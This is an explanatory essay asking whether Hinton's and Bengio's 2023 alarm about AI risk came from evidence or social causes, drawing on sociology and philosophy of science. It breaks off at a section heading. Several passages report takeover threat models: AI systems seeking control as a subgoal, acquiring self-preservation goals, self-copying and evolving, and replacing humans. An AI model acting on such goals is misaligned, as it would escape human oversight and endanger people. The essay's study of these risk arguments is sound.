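# Why leading AI researchers became worried about AI risk in 2023: explanations from evidence and social explanations

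## What happened in 2023?

In 2023 several of the scientists who had helped create modern artificial intelligence began to warn publicly that it could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction. The best known were Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto and a vice president at Google, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same new systems but thought the warnings were wrong.

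Explanations of why Hinton and Bengio became worried about AI risk, and why they did so in 2023, fall into two groups. According to explanations from evidence (also called rational explanations), the new systems and the arguments about them gave the researchers good reason to change their minds. According to social explanations (also called sociological explanations), attention, peers, status, institutions or interests led them to change.

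### The field and its three laureates

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun work on deep learning, the method behind chatbots, image recognition and most other AI of the past decade. In deep learning, the programmer supplies examples and a procedure for learning from them, rather than writing out the steps as in a conventional program. The procedure trains a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that influence one another through connections of varying strength. "Deep" means that there are many layers. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the connections accordingly. After enough repetitions, the network can label pictures of cats without a programmer having specified what a cat looks like.

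A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, producing even essays and computer programs one piece at a time. Developers usually train the model further on conversations that people have written or graded, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM are examples of large language models.

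Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The researchers' warnings often cover other harms too, so a warning of catastrophe is not necessarily about extinction. In his June 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed a large fraction of humanity or severely damaged human rights and democracy.

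The same warnings from less eminent people would probably have drawn much less notice. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, gave Hinton, LeCun and Bengio the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. In the announcement, *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*, ACM (2019) credited Hinton with work he did with two colleagues in 1986, which showed what the backwards error-correction procedure could do. It also credited him with a 2012 system that almost halved the error rate in a prominent image-recognition contest. LeCun had developed the type of network now standard in computer vision. Bengio's work is the most closely related to the events of 2023, because he wrote a landmark paper on neural language models in 2000 and his group later introduced a form of "attention",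 a mechanism on which today's language models depend.

They had also been right when most of their field was wrong. When Hinton began graduate work in 1972, neural networks were in disrepute. *Neural Net Worth*, a Communications of the ACM article from the year of the award, quotes him as saying "People thought I was just completely crazy" and describes the three as "academic heretics who turned out to be right". By 2023 Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

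These credentials establish expertise in how neural networks learn and what it takes to make them work. It is much less clear whether that expertise extends to forecasting when machines will match people, or what would happen next. Hinton made a similar distinction in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, where he called himself an expert on the science and not on policy. LeCun had the same credentials and disagreed, so a layperson could not settle the matter by deferring to the Turing laureates.

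### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

In 2019 the laureates still described human-level AI as far off. "It might take a very long time," Bengio told Communications of the ACM, and LeCun said the smartest systems had "less common sense than a house cat".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, which let anyone with an internet connection hold a typed conversation with a large language model. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) warned that the system sometimes gave plausible-sounding but wrong answers, and that slightly rewording a question could change whether it answered correctly. OpenAI also said it had adapted ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022. This bears on the whole dispute because the underlying network was already months old at ChatGPT's release, and at least part of what was new was the conversational format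 and the free access.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated US bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4% right, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. The report also states that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors, and that its competitive programming rating was below the fifth percentile. OpenAI withheld the model's size and training details, so outside researchers had to judge the advance mainly by its results.

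The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter, an open letter dated eight days after that release. It reached the press on 29 March, by which time it had more than 1,100 signatories (Fortune, 2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but does not ask for a halt to AI research in general. It calls for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asks for new regulators, legal liability for harm, ways to identify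 machine-made content, and public money for safety research.

The letter gives several different reasons for concern. It asks whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, whether they should automate all jobs, and whether they should build minds that might eventually replace them. The last question is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The argument does not use the word "extinction", so someone could sign out of concern about misinformation or employment while thinking existential risk far-fetched. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including Bengio's. Hinton and LeCun did not sign.

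In March, while still at Google, Hinton told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and added "That's all I'll say", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. On 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview in which he announced that he had left the company. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason for leaving. He said more about the risk after his departure became public. On 3 May he told a technology conference that everyone was in the same boat with respect to "the existential threat", as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He did not call for development to stop, and he told the BBC that he expected many more benefits than risks in the short term.

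On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but LeCun did not. In a short preamble, the Center said that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern.

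The pause letter and the extinction statement ask for very different commitments. The letter calls for a specific and costly action, which people with different worries could support. The statement names the gravest worry but calls for almost nothing specific. Someone could sign it without thinking extinction likely, thinking a pause wise, or having any view on how soon the danger might come. Hinton could sign it without contradiction even though he doubted that a pause would work, since he thought China would take the lead.

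Bengio set out his position in a series of essays. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on 22 May, defined the conditions under which an autonomous system might do catastrophic harm. A set of questions and answers on catastrophic risks followed in June. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published on 12 August, he described how his concern had grown over the winter and spring, and asked why researchers who respected one another disagreed so strongly.

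### Timeline, conditional risk, attention and willingness to speak

"Hinton became worried about AI" could describe several different events. He might have come to expect powerful AI sooner, or to think it more dangerous regardless of when it arrived. He might also have started to dwell on a danger he had long acknowledged, or started to talk about it.

A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks. Much of what Hinton said in May 2023 was about timelines. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) quotes an interview in which he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He now thought this was close.

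Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if people do build AI of that ability. Someone might expect such AI within five years and think it harmless, or expect it in a century and think it deadly. A small poll in the June essay by Bengio shows how the two combine. The reader assigns four probabilities, assuming throughout that governments make no relevant change to regulation:

- P<sub>A</sub>: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
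- P<sub>B</sub>: if so, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something whose success would be catastrophic.
- P<sub>C</sub>: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- P<sub>D</sub>: if either of those things happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then approximately

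P<sub>A</sub> × [1 − (1 − P<sub>B</sub>) × (1 − P<sub>C</sub>)] × (1 − P<sub>D</sub>).

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous instructions occurs, if they are independent. The timeline enters the formula through P<sub>A</sub>, and everything after that term is conditional risk.

Suppose a researcher puts P<sub>B</sub> at 50%, P<sub>C</sub> at 20% and P<sub>D</sub> at 90%. The bracket comes to 0.6 and the last factor to 0.1, for a conditional risk of 6%. If the researcher thinks superhuman AI within ten years is only 5% likely, the overall risk is 0.3%. Now a surprising new model appears and P<sub>A</sub> goes up to 50%. The overall risk becomes 3%, ten times what it was, though the researcher thinks superhuman AI exactly as dangerous as before. (Real opinions are not quite so separable. Slower progress gives people more time to prepare, as Bengio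 points out, so someone whose timeline shortens has some reason to raise the conditional risk too.)

Attention is harder to quantify. Salience usually means how strongly something holds a person's attention, as distinct from how probable they think it is. Many people who live near a geological fault could sensibly estimate the chance of a serious earthquake, yet go months without thinking about it. After a tremor they think about it constantly, perhaps with the same estimate. Bengio wrote in his August essay that before 2023 thoughts of catastrophe "did not have a stronghold on my conscious mind". This describes his attention, and we can't infer from it what probability he would have given.

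Another factor is how willing researchers were to speak publicly. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. After leaving, he told the BBC that he "can now just speak freely". Outsiders mostly see what researchers say in public, so they can mistake someone who has stopped holding back for someone who has changed their mind.

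Bengio's history shows how one of these can change without the others. Around 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that humanity could lose control of highly capable machines whose goals differ from its own. Bengio recalled four years later that he had understood the argument and become more aware of a possible existential risk, which is a shift in something close to conditional risk. But he still thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and he continued the same research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophic outcomes. If a pollster had asked him only whether superhuman AI could be dangerous in principle, his answers in 2019 and 2023 might have been nearly the same.

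## How can an explanation from evidence be told apart from a social one?

Bengio understood Russell's argument around 2019 but continued the same research for about four more years. One could explain his later change by the language models that appeared in the meantime, or by the discussion of them that began among colleagues, in the press and in open letters. Historians, philosophers and sociologists of science have argued since the 1970s about how to choose between explanations like these. Most of their examples come from older sciences such as chemistry and biology, but much of the reasoning applies here too.

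### Bloor's symmetry principle and Laudan's rule

In 1976 David Bloor, a sociologist of science at the University of Edinburgh, published *Knowledge and Social Imagery*. Many earlier sociologists had used social causes to explain scientific errors and had left accepted science to the philosophers. Bloor thought sociologists should explain both, so he needed a definition of knowledge that did not depend on anyone being right. *Paradigms, research communities, and the rationality of science* (2012) quotes his definition of knowledge as "whatever people take to be knowledge".

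*Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* reproduces Bloor's four requirements for the sociology of knowledge. Sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs. They should be impartial, explaining true beliefs as well as false ones, and rational beliefs as well as irrational ones. They should follow the symmetry principle, under which "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs". And they should explain their own theories in the same way.

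The symmetry principle allows evidence to influence belief. Bloor expected causes "apart from social ones" to help bring about a belief, and what a scientist saw in an experiment can be one of them. He objected to switching from one kind of cause to another according to who turned out to be right. A historian breaks this rule if they explain Antoine Lavoisier's belief in oxygen by his experiments, but Joseph Priestley's lifelong resistance to it by stubbornness. Priestley also did experiments, and Lavoisier may have been just as stubborn.

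The American philosopher Larry Laudan defended a contrary rule in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), that explanations should turn to social causes only where a belief's rational merits do not explain why someone held it. If Lavoisier accepted oxygen because his measurements supported it, that explains his belief, and the historian does not need to consider his income. "Rational" here means reasonable given the problems and information of the time, so a false belief can be rational. In a 1984 critique of Bloor, Laudan denied that he was treating rational beliefs as uncaused, since a belief can have causes that are not social. Bloor replied, and the argument went on for decades. Feher (1996), for example, maintained that Laudan's case against symmetry was fallacious.

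A historian of 2023 who followed Bloor would ask the same questions about Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: which models each had used and when, what each already believed about how such models work, who their friends and employers were, and what each would have lost by taking the opposite position. If the historian explains LeCun's calm by his job at Meta, they must also consider how Hinton's job at Google affected his opinions. Explaining Hinton's alarm by GPT-4's abilities likewise requires finding out what LeCun thought of those abilities.

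A follower of Laudan would begin by reconstructing what Hinton knew in the spring of 2023 and asking whether it justified what he came to believe. They could judge each belief separately, and might conclude that the new models fully justified his shorter timeline but did little to justify his higher estimate of the conditional risk. Only that higher estimate would then need a social explanation.

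Laudan's rule is hard to apply to an ongoing dispute, because the historian must first decide which beliefs were reasonable. This is fairly easy with oxygen, but well-informed people still disagree about AI risk. Two historians on opposite sides could both follow the rule, and one would look for social causes of Hinton's alarm while the other looked for social causes of LeCun's calm. People can also have a good reason for a belief without holding it for that reason. For example, a student may believe a theorem because the teacher said so, even though the student's textbook contains a valid proof.

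Bloor's principle avoids both problems, but a historian who lists the same types of cause for Hinton and LeCun still does not know how much each one mattered. It seems best to ask the same questions about everyone, as Bloor recommends, while accepting Laudan's point that a good reason can be the actual cause of a belief. When it is, there may be nothing left for a social cause to explain.

### How the two kinds of cause work together

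Social causes often affect beliefs through evidence. Publicity can lead a researcher to try a system or read an argument that they would otherwise have ignored, and the system or argument then persuades them.

Suppose that in an ordinary year, 10 out of 1,000 machine learning researchers look carefully at the case for catastrophic risk, and 3 of them are persuaded. Then a chatbot becomes a worldwide sensation, and 200 of the researchers look and 60 are persuaded. There are twenty times as many newly worried researchers, but the share persuaded is still 30%, so the whole increase comes from more researchers looking at the case. Yet all 60 would truthfully say that they changed their minds after examining the evidence.

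Now suppose that the case had persuaded 120 of the 200. The share would have doubled to 60%, which extra attention alone would not explain, unless it drew in readers who were easier to persuade. The evidence might have become stronger, or agreeing might have become more comfortable because respected colleagues already agreed. A count of worried researchers can't distinguish a rise in attention from a rise in the share persuaded without also knowing how many people looked.

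A researcher's employer partly determined which evidence they could examine first-hand. In 2022 Google kept its strongest language models largely inside the company, and OpenAI later withheld GPT-4's size and training details from everyone outside OpenAI.

Colleagues' opinions fit both kinds of explanation. If a careful colleague who knows the subject changes their mind, that is peer influence, but it is also some reason to reconsider one's own view, as a second doctor's diagnosis would be. A researcher who follows the colleague because the colleague probably noticed something is responding to indirect evidence. To an outside observer, this can look the same as following the colleague to avoid social friction.

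### Contrastive questions

It helps to ask a narrower question of the form "Why this rather than that?", because "Was it the evidence or the social setting?" has no good answer if both contributed. Philosophers call the answer to a "rather than" question a contrastive explanation. The choice of alternative matters because anything common to both sides can't explain the difference between them.

Consider three questions about Bengio:

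- Why did he warn publicly in 2023 rather than in 2020? His character was presumably much the same in both years, and he already knew Russell's argument in 2020. The new models are a candidate, and so is the publicity around them.
- Why did he warn when LeCun did not? Both men could use GPT-4 and both could read the newspapers, so neither GPT-4 nor the newspapers can be the whole answer. Their earlier beliefs, their employers and their friends are better candidates.
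- Why did he warn about catastrophe rather than only about misinformation or unemployment? A general fear of powerful technology would not explain this. A specific argument about losing control of machines might.

GPT-4 could therefore be a large part of the answer to the question about 2020 but almost no part of the answer to the one about LeCun. If one person says "it was GPT-4" and another says "it was Bengio's temperament," they may be answering different questions, and both could be right.

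The choice of contrast can also bias the result. Someone who compares only people who saw the same models will keep finding personal and social causes, because the models don't vary in that comparison, while someone who compares only different years will find it easy to credit the models. The philosophers Nick Tosh and Tim Lewens made a related complaint about Bloor's school. They understood its explanations as contrastive and argued that its members unduly restricted the range of alternatives a legitimate explanation could address. In *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, Jeff Kochan replied that Tosh and Lewens had misunderstood the school's overall aims. A master's thesis, *Contrastive evaluation of explanations in studies of scientific knowledge*, proposes replacing Bloor's requirement with "contrastive symmetry", which would allow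 a wider range of explanations depending on the context. Whoever is right about Bloor, it is sensible to try several contrasts before deciding how much of the worry to attribute to evidence and how much to social causes.

Two people with the same evidence can reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs, not because of social influence. A researcher who had long thought that text alone could never produce real understanding might reasonably change their views less after seeing GPT-4 than a colleague without that belief. The same question then applies to the earlier belief, which could have come from evidence, a teacher, or both.

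### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what we would expect to find if researchers became worried mainly because of evidence or mainly for social reasons. An observation helps to decide between these explanations only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other, so the last column gives a reason why each test could mislead.

| Test | If evidence did most of the work | If social causes did most of the work | Why the test could mislead |
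|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern follows a person's own contact with new systems or arguments, even when that came before the publicity | Concern follows publicity, colleagues' declarations or a change of job, even in people who already knew the systems well | ChatGPT brought new experience and publicity at the same time |
| Specificity of the reasons | The person names a result or argument, and the earlier belief that it overturned | The reasons are general, repeat phrases already in circulation, or were equally available years earlier | People can find good specific reasons after changing their minds |
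| Colleagues with the same evidence | Most move in the same direction, and those who do not can point to a different technical assumption | Opinions divide by employer, friendship or research group | Friends and co-workers also share evidence and assumptions |
| Direction of personal interest | Some people change at a real cost to themselves | People change when the cost of doing so falls or the reward rises | One act can carry both costs and rewards, as when someone gives up a salary and gains an audience |
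| Persistence after attention fades | Concern lasts while the evidence stands, and rises or falls with new results | Concern fades with the news coverage, or lasts only where jobs and reputations now depend on it | A public commitment can hold someone to a position, and later models supply new evidence |

Timing may be the most informative of these tests, because some people encountered the evidence and the publicity at different times. OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT by early 2022, but the public didn't learn of ChatGPT until that November. If the abilities of such models were enough to cause alarm, at least some of the people who used them during those months should have become alarmed then. If almost nobody did until newspapers began covering ChatGPT, publicity would look more important. This test requires dated records of what people thought in 2022, not just their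 later recollections.

Personal interest is probably the least reliable test, since an inventive critic can find a selfish motive for nearly any behaviour. The critic can say that a researcher who warns about AI wants fame and that one who stays silent is protecting a salary. Motives assigned this way don't explain why a researcher spoke up or stayed silent. The test works better when someone specifies in advance which way the interest pushes, and then checks people whose interest pushed the other way.

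### What self-reports can show

Psychologists have good reasons to treat people's own accounts of why they changed their minds with caution, although asking them is the most obvious way to find out.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their own studies, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop to judge which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it.

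Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often do not observe the process that leads to their judgement, and instead come up with a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. In several of the experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. On this view, self-reports still tend to be correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

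When a researcher says that a startling chatbot made them worried about AI, the statement alone does little to show whether social influence also contributed. The chatbot is a plausible cause, so the researcher may be right. But it is also easier to notice than the influence of six months of conversations with worried friends, so the researcher would probably give the same answer even if those conversations had caused half of the change.

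Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their own past that observers do not, including what they were paying attention to and what they felt and intended. So a researcher's report that "I read this book in 2019" or "I seldom thought about it" deserves more trust than "this is why I changed." Choosing stockings in a shop is also very different from reconsidering one's life's work over several months. People who reconsider their work often write down their reasoning as they go, so others can check whether the steps lead to the conclusion and whether the person applies the same reasoning elsewhere.

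Scientists' explanations of one another are also biased in favour of their own side. For *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay interviewed biochemists who had been through a long dispute about how cells capture energy from food. The biochemists generally explained their own position by the experimental evidence and their opponents' position by such things as stubbornness, rivalry, personal dislike or failure to understand the theory. Both sides did this, so such explanations are little help in judging which side had the evidence.

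Worried researchers are likely to attribute their colleagues' lack of worry to money or wishful thinking, and unworried researchers are likely to attribute the worry to hype. Neither accusation should count for much without independent support.

People who change their minds may also explain their old view as they would an opponent's. Bengio, for example, gave a psychological cause for his earlier belief when he said he had been "somehow looking the other way" before 2023. His explanation may well be accurate, but it also fits the pattern that Gilbert and Mulkay found, in which people attribute error to social or psychological causes and correct belief to the facts.

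### How researchers tested earlier changes of scientific opinion

Much of the suspicion about sudden conversions comes from the physicist Max Planck, who wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it, not because they are convinced. If this were generally true, evidence would rarely change the minds of established scientists, and a 75-year-old who revised his opinion of his own field would be an exception that needed a special explanation.

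David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the idea in *Planck's Principle* (1978), using British scientists' acceptance of evolution after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. They found that age had a small effect, accounting for less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. The minority who still rejected evolution after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than those who had accepted it. But among the scientists who accepted it within the decade, age was unrelated to how quickly they did so. Most of these scientists changed their minds during their careers, many of them in middle age or later.

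The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues from cases like this one that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. He points out that plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years. Speed alone is weak evidence for his view, because fashions also spread quickly. Choosing examples from ideas that succeeded also leaves out those that scientists wrongly ignored.

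Peter Messeri's 1988 study of plate tectonics used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists. In 1963, most geologists still thought the idea that continents move was disreputable. The few scientists in the study who had adopted it by then were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. Younger scientists became more likely than older ones to adopt it only after opinion had begun to shift in 1966 and 1967. Messeri had predicted this pattern because a controversial opinion puts a senior scientist's career at less risk.

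His result is an example of both kinds of cause acting in one episode. New measurements of the sea floor explain why most geologists changed their minds in the late 1960s rather than the 1950s. Career position helps explain who was willing to change first, so one can't treat the seniority of early converts as a sign that they had better evidence.

*Planck's Principle* and Messeri's study concern great changes of theory, but the largest study of the question deals with everyday research. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined what happened to biomedical subfields after a leading scientist died. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and 3,076 narrow subfields in which those scientists had recently published. They compared the change in publications in these subfields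 after the death with the change over the same period in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as the general growth of medical research.

Papers by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the matched subfields, while papers by people who had never collaborated with them rose by 8.6%. Total output rose by about 5.2%, although this estimate is imprecise. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so the increase from non-collaborators outweighed the collaborators' decline. The non-collaborators' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

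Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep others out. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. After an eminent scientist died, fewer newcomers entered subfields where the scientist's collaborators formed a close network or held positions that let them limit access to funding and publication.

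This is strong evidence that one eminent person's presence can affect what others work on, even without obstruction, but much weaker evidence about what they believe. The study counts papers and grants, and an outsider who avoided a subfield may have privately disagreed with its leader all along. The paper also warns against applying its results to sciences where collaboration is structured differently. More recent work has not settled Planck's claim either. Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service, describes the evidence as mixed while reporting a new study in which older scientists produced fewer disruptive ideas than younger ones. Even a strong effect of age on producing new ideas would not show that older scientists resist evidence, because producing an idea is different from accepting someone else's.

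The study of scientists' deaths works as a test of social influence because a death removes a powerful person from a subfield without changing the experimental results. ChatGPT's release changed both the evidence and the social conditions, since it gave researchers something new to examine and made AI front-page news within weeks. Hinton's resignation from Google is a closer comparison because it changed what he felt free to say about AI without giving him new evidence about how dangerous AI was.

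## What do Hinton and Bengio say changed their minds, and does the record agree?

Hinton's departure from Google helps explain why he spoke more freely in May 2023, but not what he had come to believe. He explained his change of mind in interviews that spring, and Bengio explained his in the August essay. Both had also discussed the future of AI publicly years earlier, so we can check some of their 2023 recollections against those earlier statements.

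### Hinton in 2015 and 2023

Khatchadourian (2015) reported in *The Doomsday Invention* a conversation at the Royal Society in London between Hinton and Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose recent best-selling book argued that advanced AI might cause human extinction. Hinton did not expect anyone to achieve AI for decades. "No sooner than 2070," he said, and then "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

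Hinton explained "hopeless" to Bostrom by saying that political systems would use AI to terrorise people, and that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. He didn't cite machines taking over as a reason. Bostrom asked why he did the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

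Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton said it was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired the mother to respond, but that otherwise there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton made the same argument in *‘We may be history’* (2023), a Spectator interview held just after the news of his departure from Google. The only example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was still a baby controlling its mother. The table compares his answers on the two occasions.

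| Question | November 2015 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When might machines match or overtake people? | Not before 2070 | Maybe in 20 years, maybe in 5 |
| Can less intelligent things control more intelligent ones? | Rarely, though a baby can control its mother | The same answer, with the same exception |
| What is the danger? | Governments will use AI to terrorise people | Digital intelligence may replace people, and bad actors may misuse it |
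| Why do the research? | Discovery is "too sweet" | The benefits had looked great and certain, the risks distant and uncertain |

Hinton's timeline changed the most. Five to 20 years from May 2023 means 2028 to 2043, and even 2043 is 27 years before the earliest date he had allowed in 2015. His doubt about control hardly changed. In terms of Bengio's poll, Hinton had greatly raised P<sub>A</sub>, the chance that superhuman AI comes soon, and kept one of his main reasons for thinking it dangerous.

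In *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, Lambert (2023) asked Hinton why the prospect of such machines in 2070 had not alarmed him. Hinton answered that events in his children's lifetime matter much more to him than later ones, and that people are just like that. He could therefore have cared more in 2023 without changing his view of how dangerous the machines would be.

In the same month as the Cambridge talk where Hinton repeated his warnings, LeCun tweeted that "Geoff only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago". That isn't quite right, since the 2015 conversation shows that Hinton already had the argument about control. But he seems to have done little with it. He told The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat", and Bengio said much the same of himself.

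Hinton's memory of his old view of the brain is less consistent. He told the Cambridge audience that he had long believed machine intelligence could not surpass biological intelligence. A few days later he told Lambert that he had always expected AI to catch up with the brain, and that only the speed surprised him. The 2015 conversation fits the second version better, because he would have had no reason to discuss controlling more intelligent machines if he thought they were impossible. Perhaps he meant that the existing kinds of neural networks would remain inferior until someone made them more like brains. He told The Spectator that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had thought of neural networks as "kind of wimpy attempts to mimic the brain".

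Hinton's answers about his motives differ more seriously. In 2023 he called his decision to work on AI "a wise decision at the time", given how the benefits and risks had looked. In 2015 he had set aside the usual arguments and said the truth was that he found discovery irresistible. The earlier answer seems more trustworthy, because he gave it while he was still doing the work and it does him less credit. His 2023 answer therefore makes at least one of his past choices look more carefully reasoned than his 2015 answer did.

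### From a joke to a better form of intelligence

When The Spectator asked Hinton what had changed, he first mentioned PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. To explain a pun, a system has to find two meanings of a word and work out why the less obvious one is surprising.

Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, gives an example with ChatGPT. Fox News had asked Hinton for an interview, and he wrote the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron." He then asked ChatGPT to explain the joke, and it answered that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it added that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

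Hinton thinks a system that can do this understands what it is saying. He told Rothman that a system can't become really good at predicting the next word without understanding the text, so training it to predict forces it to understand. This was his reply to the usual objection that a language model only predicts the next word. When Lambert asked for the strongest argument against his position, Hinton said it was all a question of whether ChatGPT understands what it says, which he believed and LeCun did not.

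He also estimated that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, at least ten trillion of which store knowledge, and that ChatGPT has about one trillion. Yet Brown reported that he said at the May technology conference that such models know a thousand times as much as a person. On those figures, a model stores at least 10,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain does. Nobody knows how to count knowledge precisely, so this can only be a rough impression. But if it is even roughly right, the procedure that trains the models may be better than whatever the brain uses. Time reported that, at the rate they were growing, the models might have 100 trillion connections in less than five years.

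The rest of Hinton's argument came from his work on how much power neural networks use. The brain runs on about 30 watts, and large digital models need far more, so in his last years at Google he looked for ways to run neural networks on low-power analog hardware. A digital computer represents the strength of each connection as a number, which its circuits process the same way every time. An analog device represents the strength by a physical quantity, such as how easily current flows through a component. This can save a lot of power, but no two components behave exactly alike.

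That creates a difficulty for backpropagation, the usual backwards error-correction procedure, because it requires exact knowledge of what the network computed on the way forward, which an analog device does not provide. In November 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which avoids the backward step. According to *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023), he suggested that it was a more plausible model of learning in the brain and could use very low-power analog hardware to train much larger networks with much less power.

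A second drawback of analog hardware is that the connection strengths a network learns on one device suit that device's quirks and would not work properly on another. When the device breaks, what the network learned is lost. Brains have the same limitation, but digital models do not, because a computer can copy their connection strengths exactly.

Exact copies can also learn together. For example, a thousand copies of a model can each be trained on different books. Each copy computes how its connections should change in response to its own books, the computers average these changes, and every copy applies the result. Every copy has then learned from all the books. This works only because a given connection does the same job in every copy. Two people can't average their brains this way, since no connection in one corresponds exactly to a connection in the other, so they have to share what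 they've learned by talking.

Talking is slow. Bengio, who credited Hinton's Cambridge talk with a good explanation of this argument, put the rate of spoken language at 39 bits per second. If a model has a trillion connections and a computer stores each one in 16 bits, sending them all at the speed of speech would take about 13,000 years. A data link that carries ten gigabits per second would take less than half an hour. (This exaggerates the difference, because a speaker can rely on what the listener already knows.)

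Hinton concluded from all this that digital intelligence "might just be a much better form of intelligence", despite the energy it uses. "If it is, it'll replace us," he told The Spectator. Greater intelligence would not lead to replacement by itself, but he also argued that people will let AI systems set subgoals, because that makes the systems more efficient, and that more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. He also thought that AI systems might evolve. If one began to copy itself, the system best at copying itself would displace the others, and being nice to humans might not help it. His 2015 doubt about whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves still applied.

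Much of this argument relied on facts Hinton had known for years. He knew that computers could copy numbers exactly, and he understood that a network can learn language without built-in rules. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, quotes him explaining the point about language in a 2018 lecture. One sign of a social explanation is that the stated reasons were equally available years earlier, and the reason about copying partly fits.

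But copying is a worrying advantage only if the model is capable. A thousand copies of a network that labels photographs would threaten nobody. Once Hinton thought that a language model understood jokes, the long-known fact that computer programs can be copied became relevant to his worries about AI. The argument is therefore a possible explanation from evidence, but it depends almost entirely on whether the models' abilities really did surprise him.

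### Whether the dates fit

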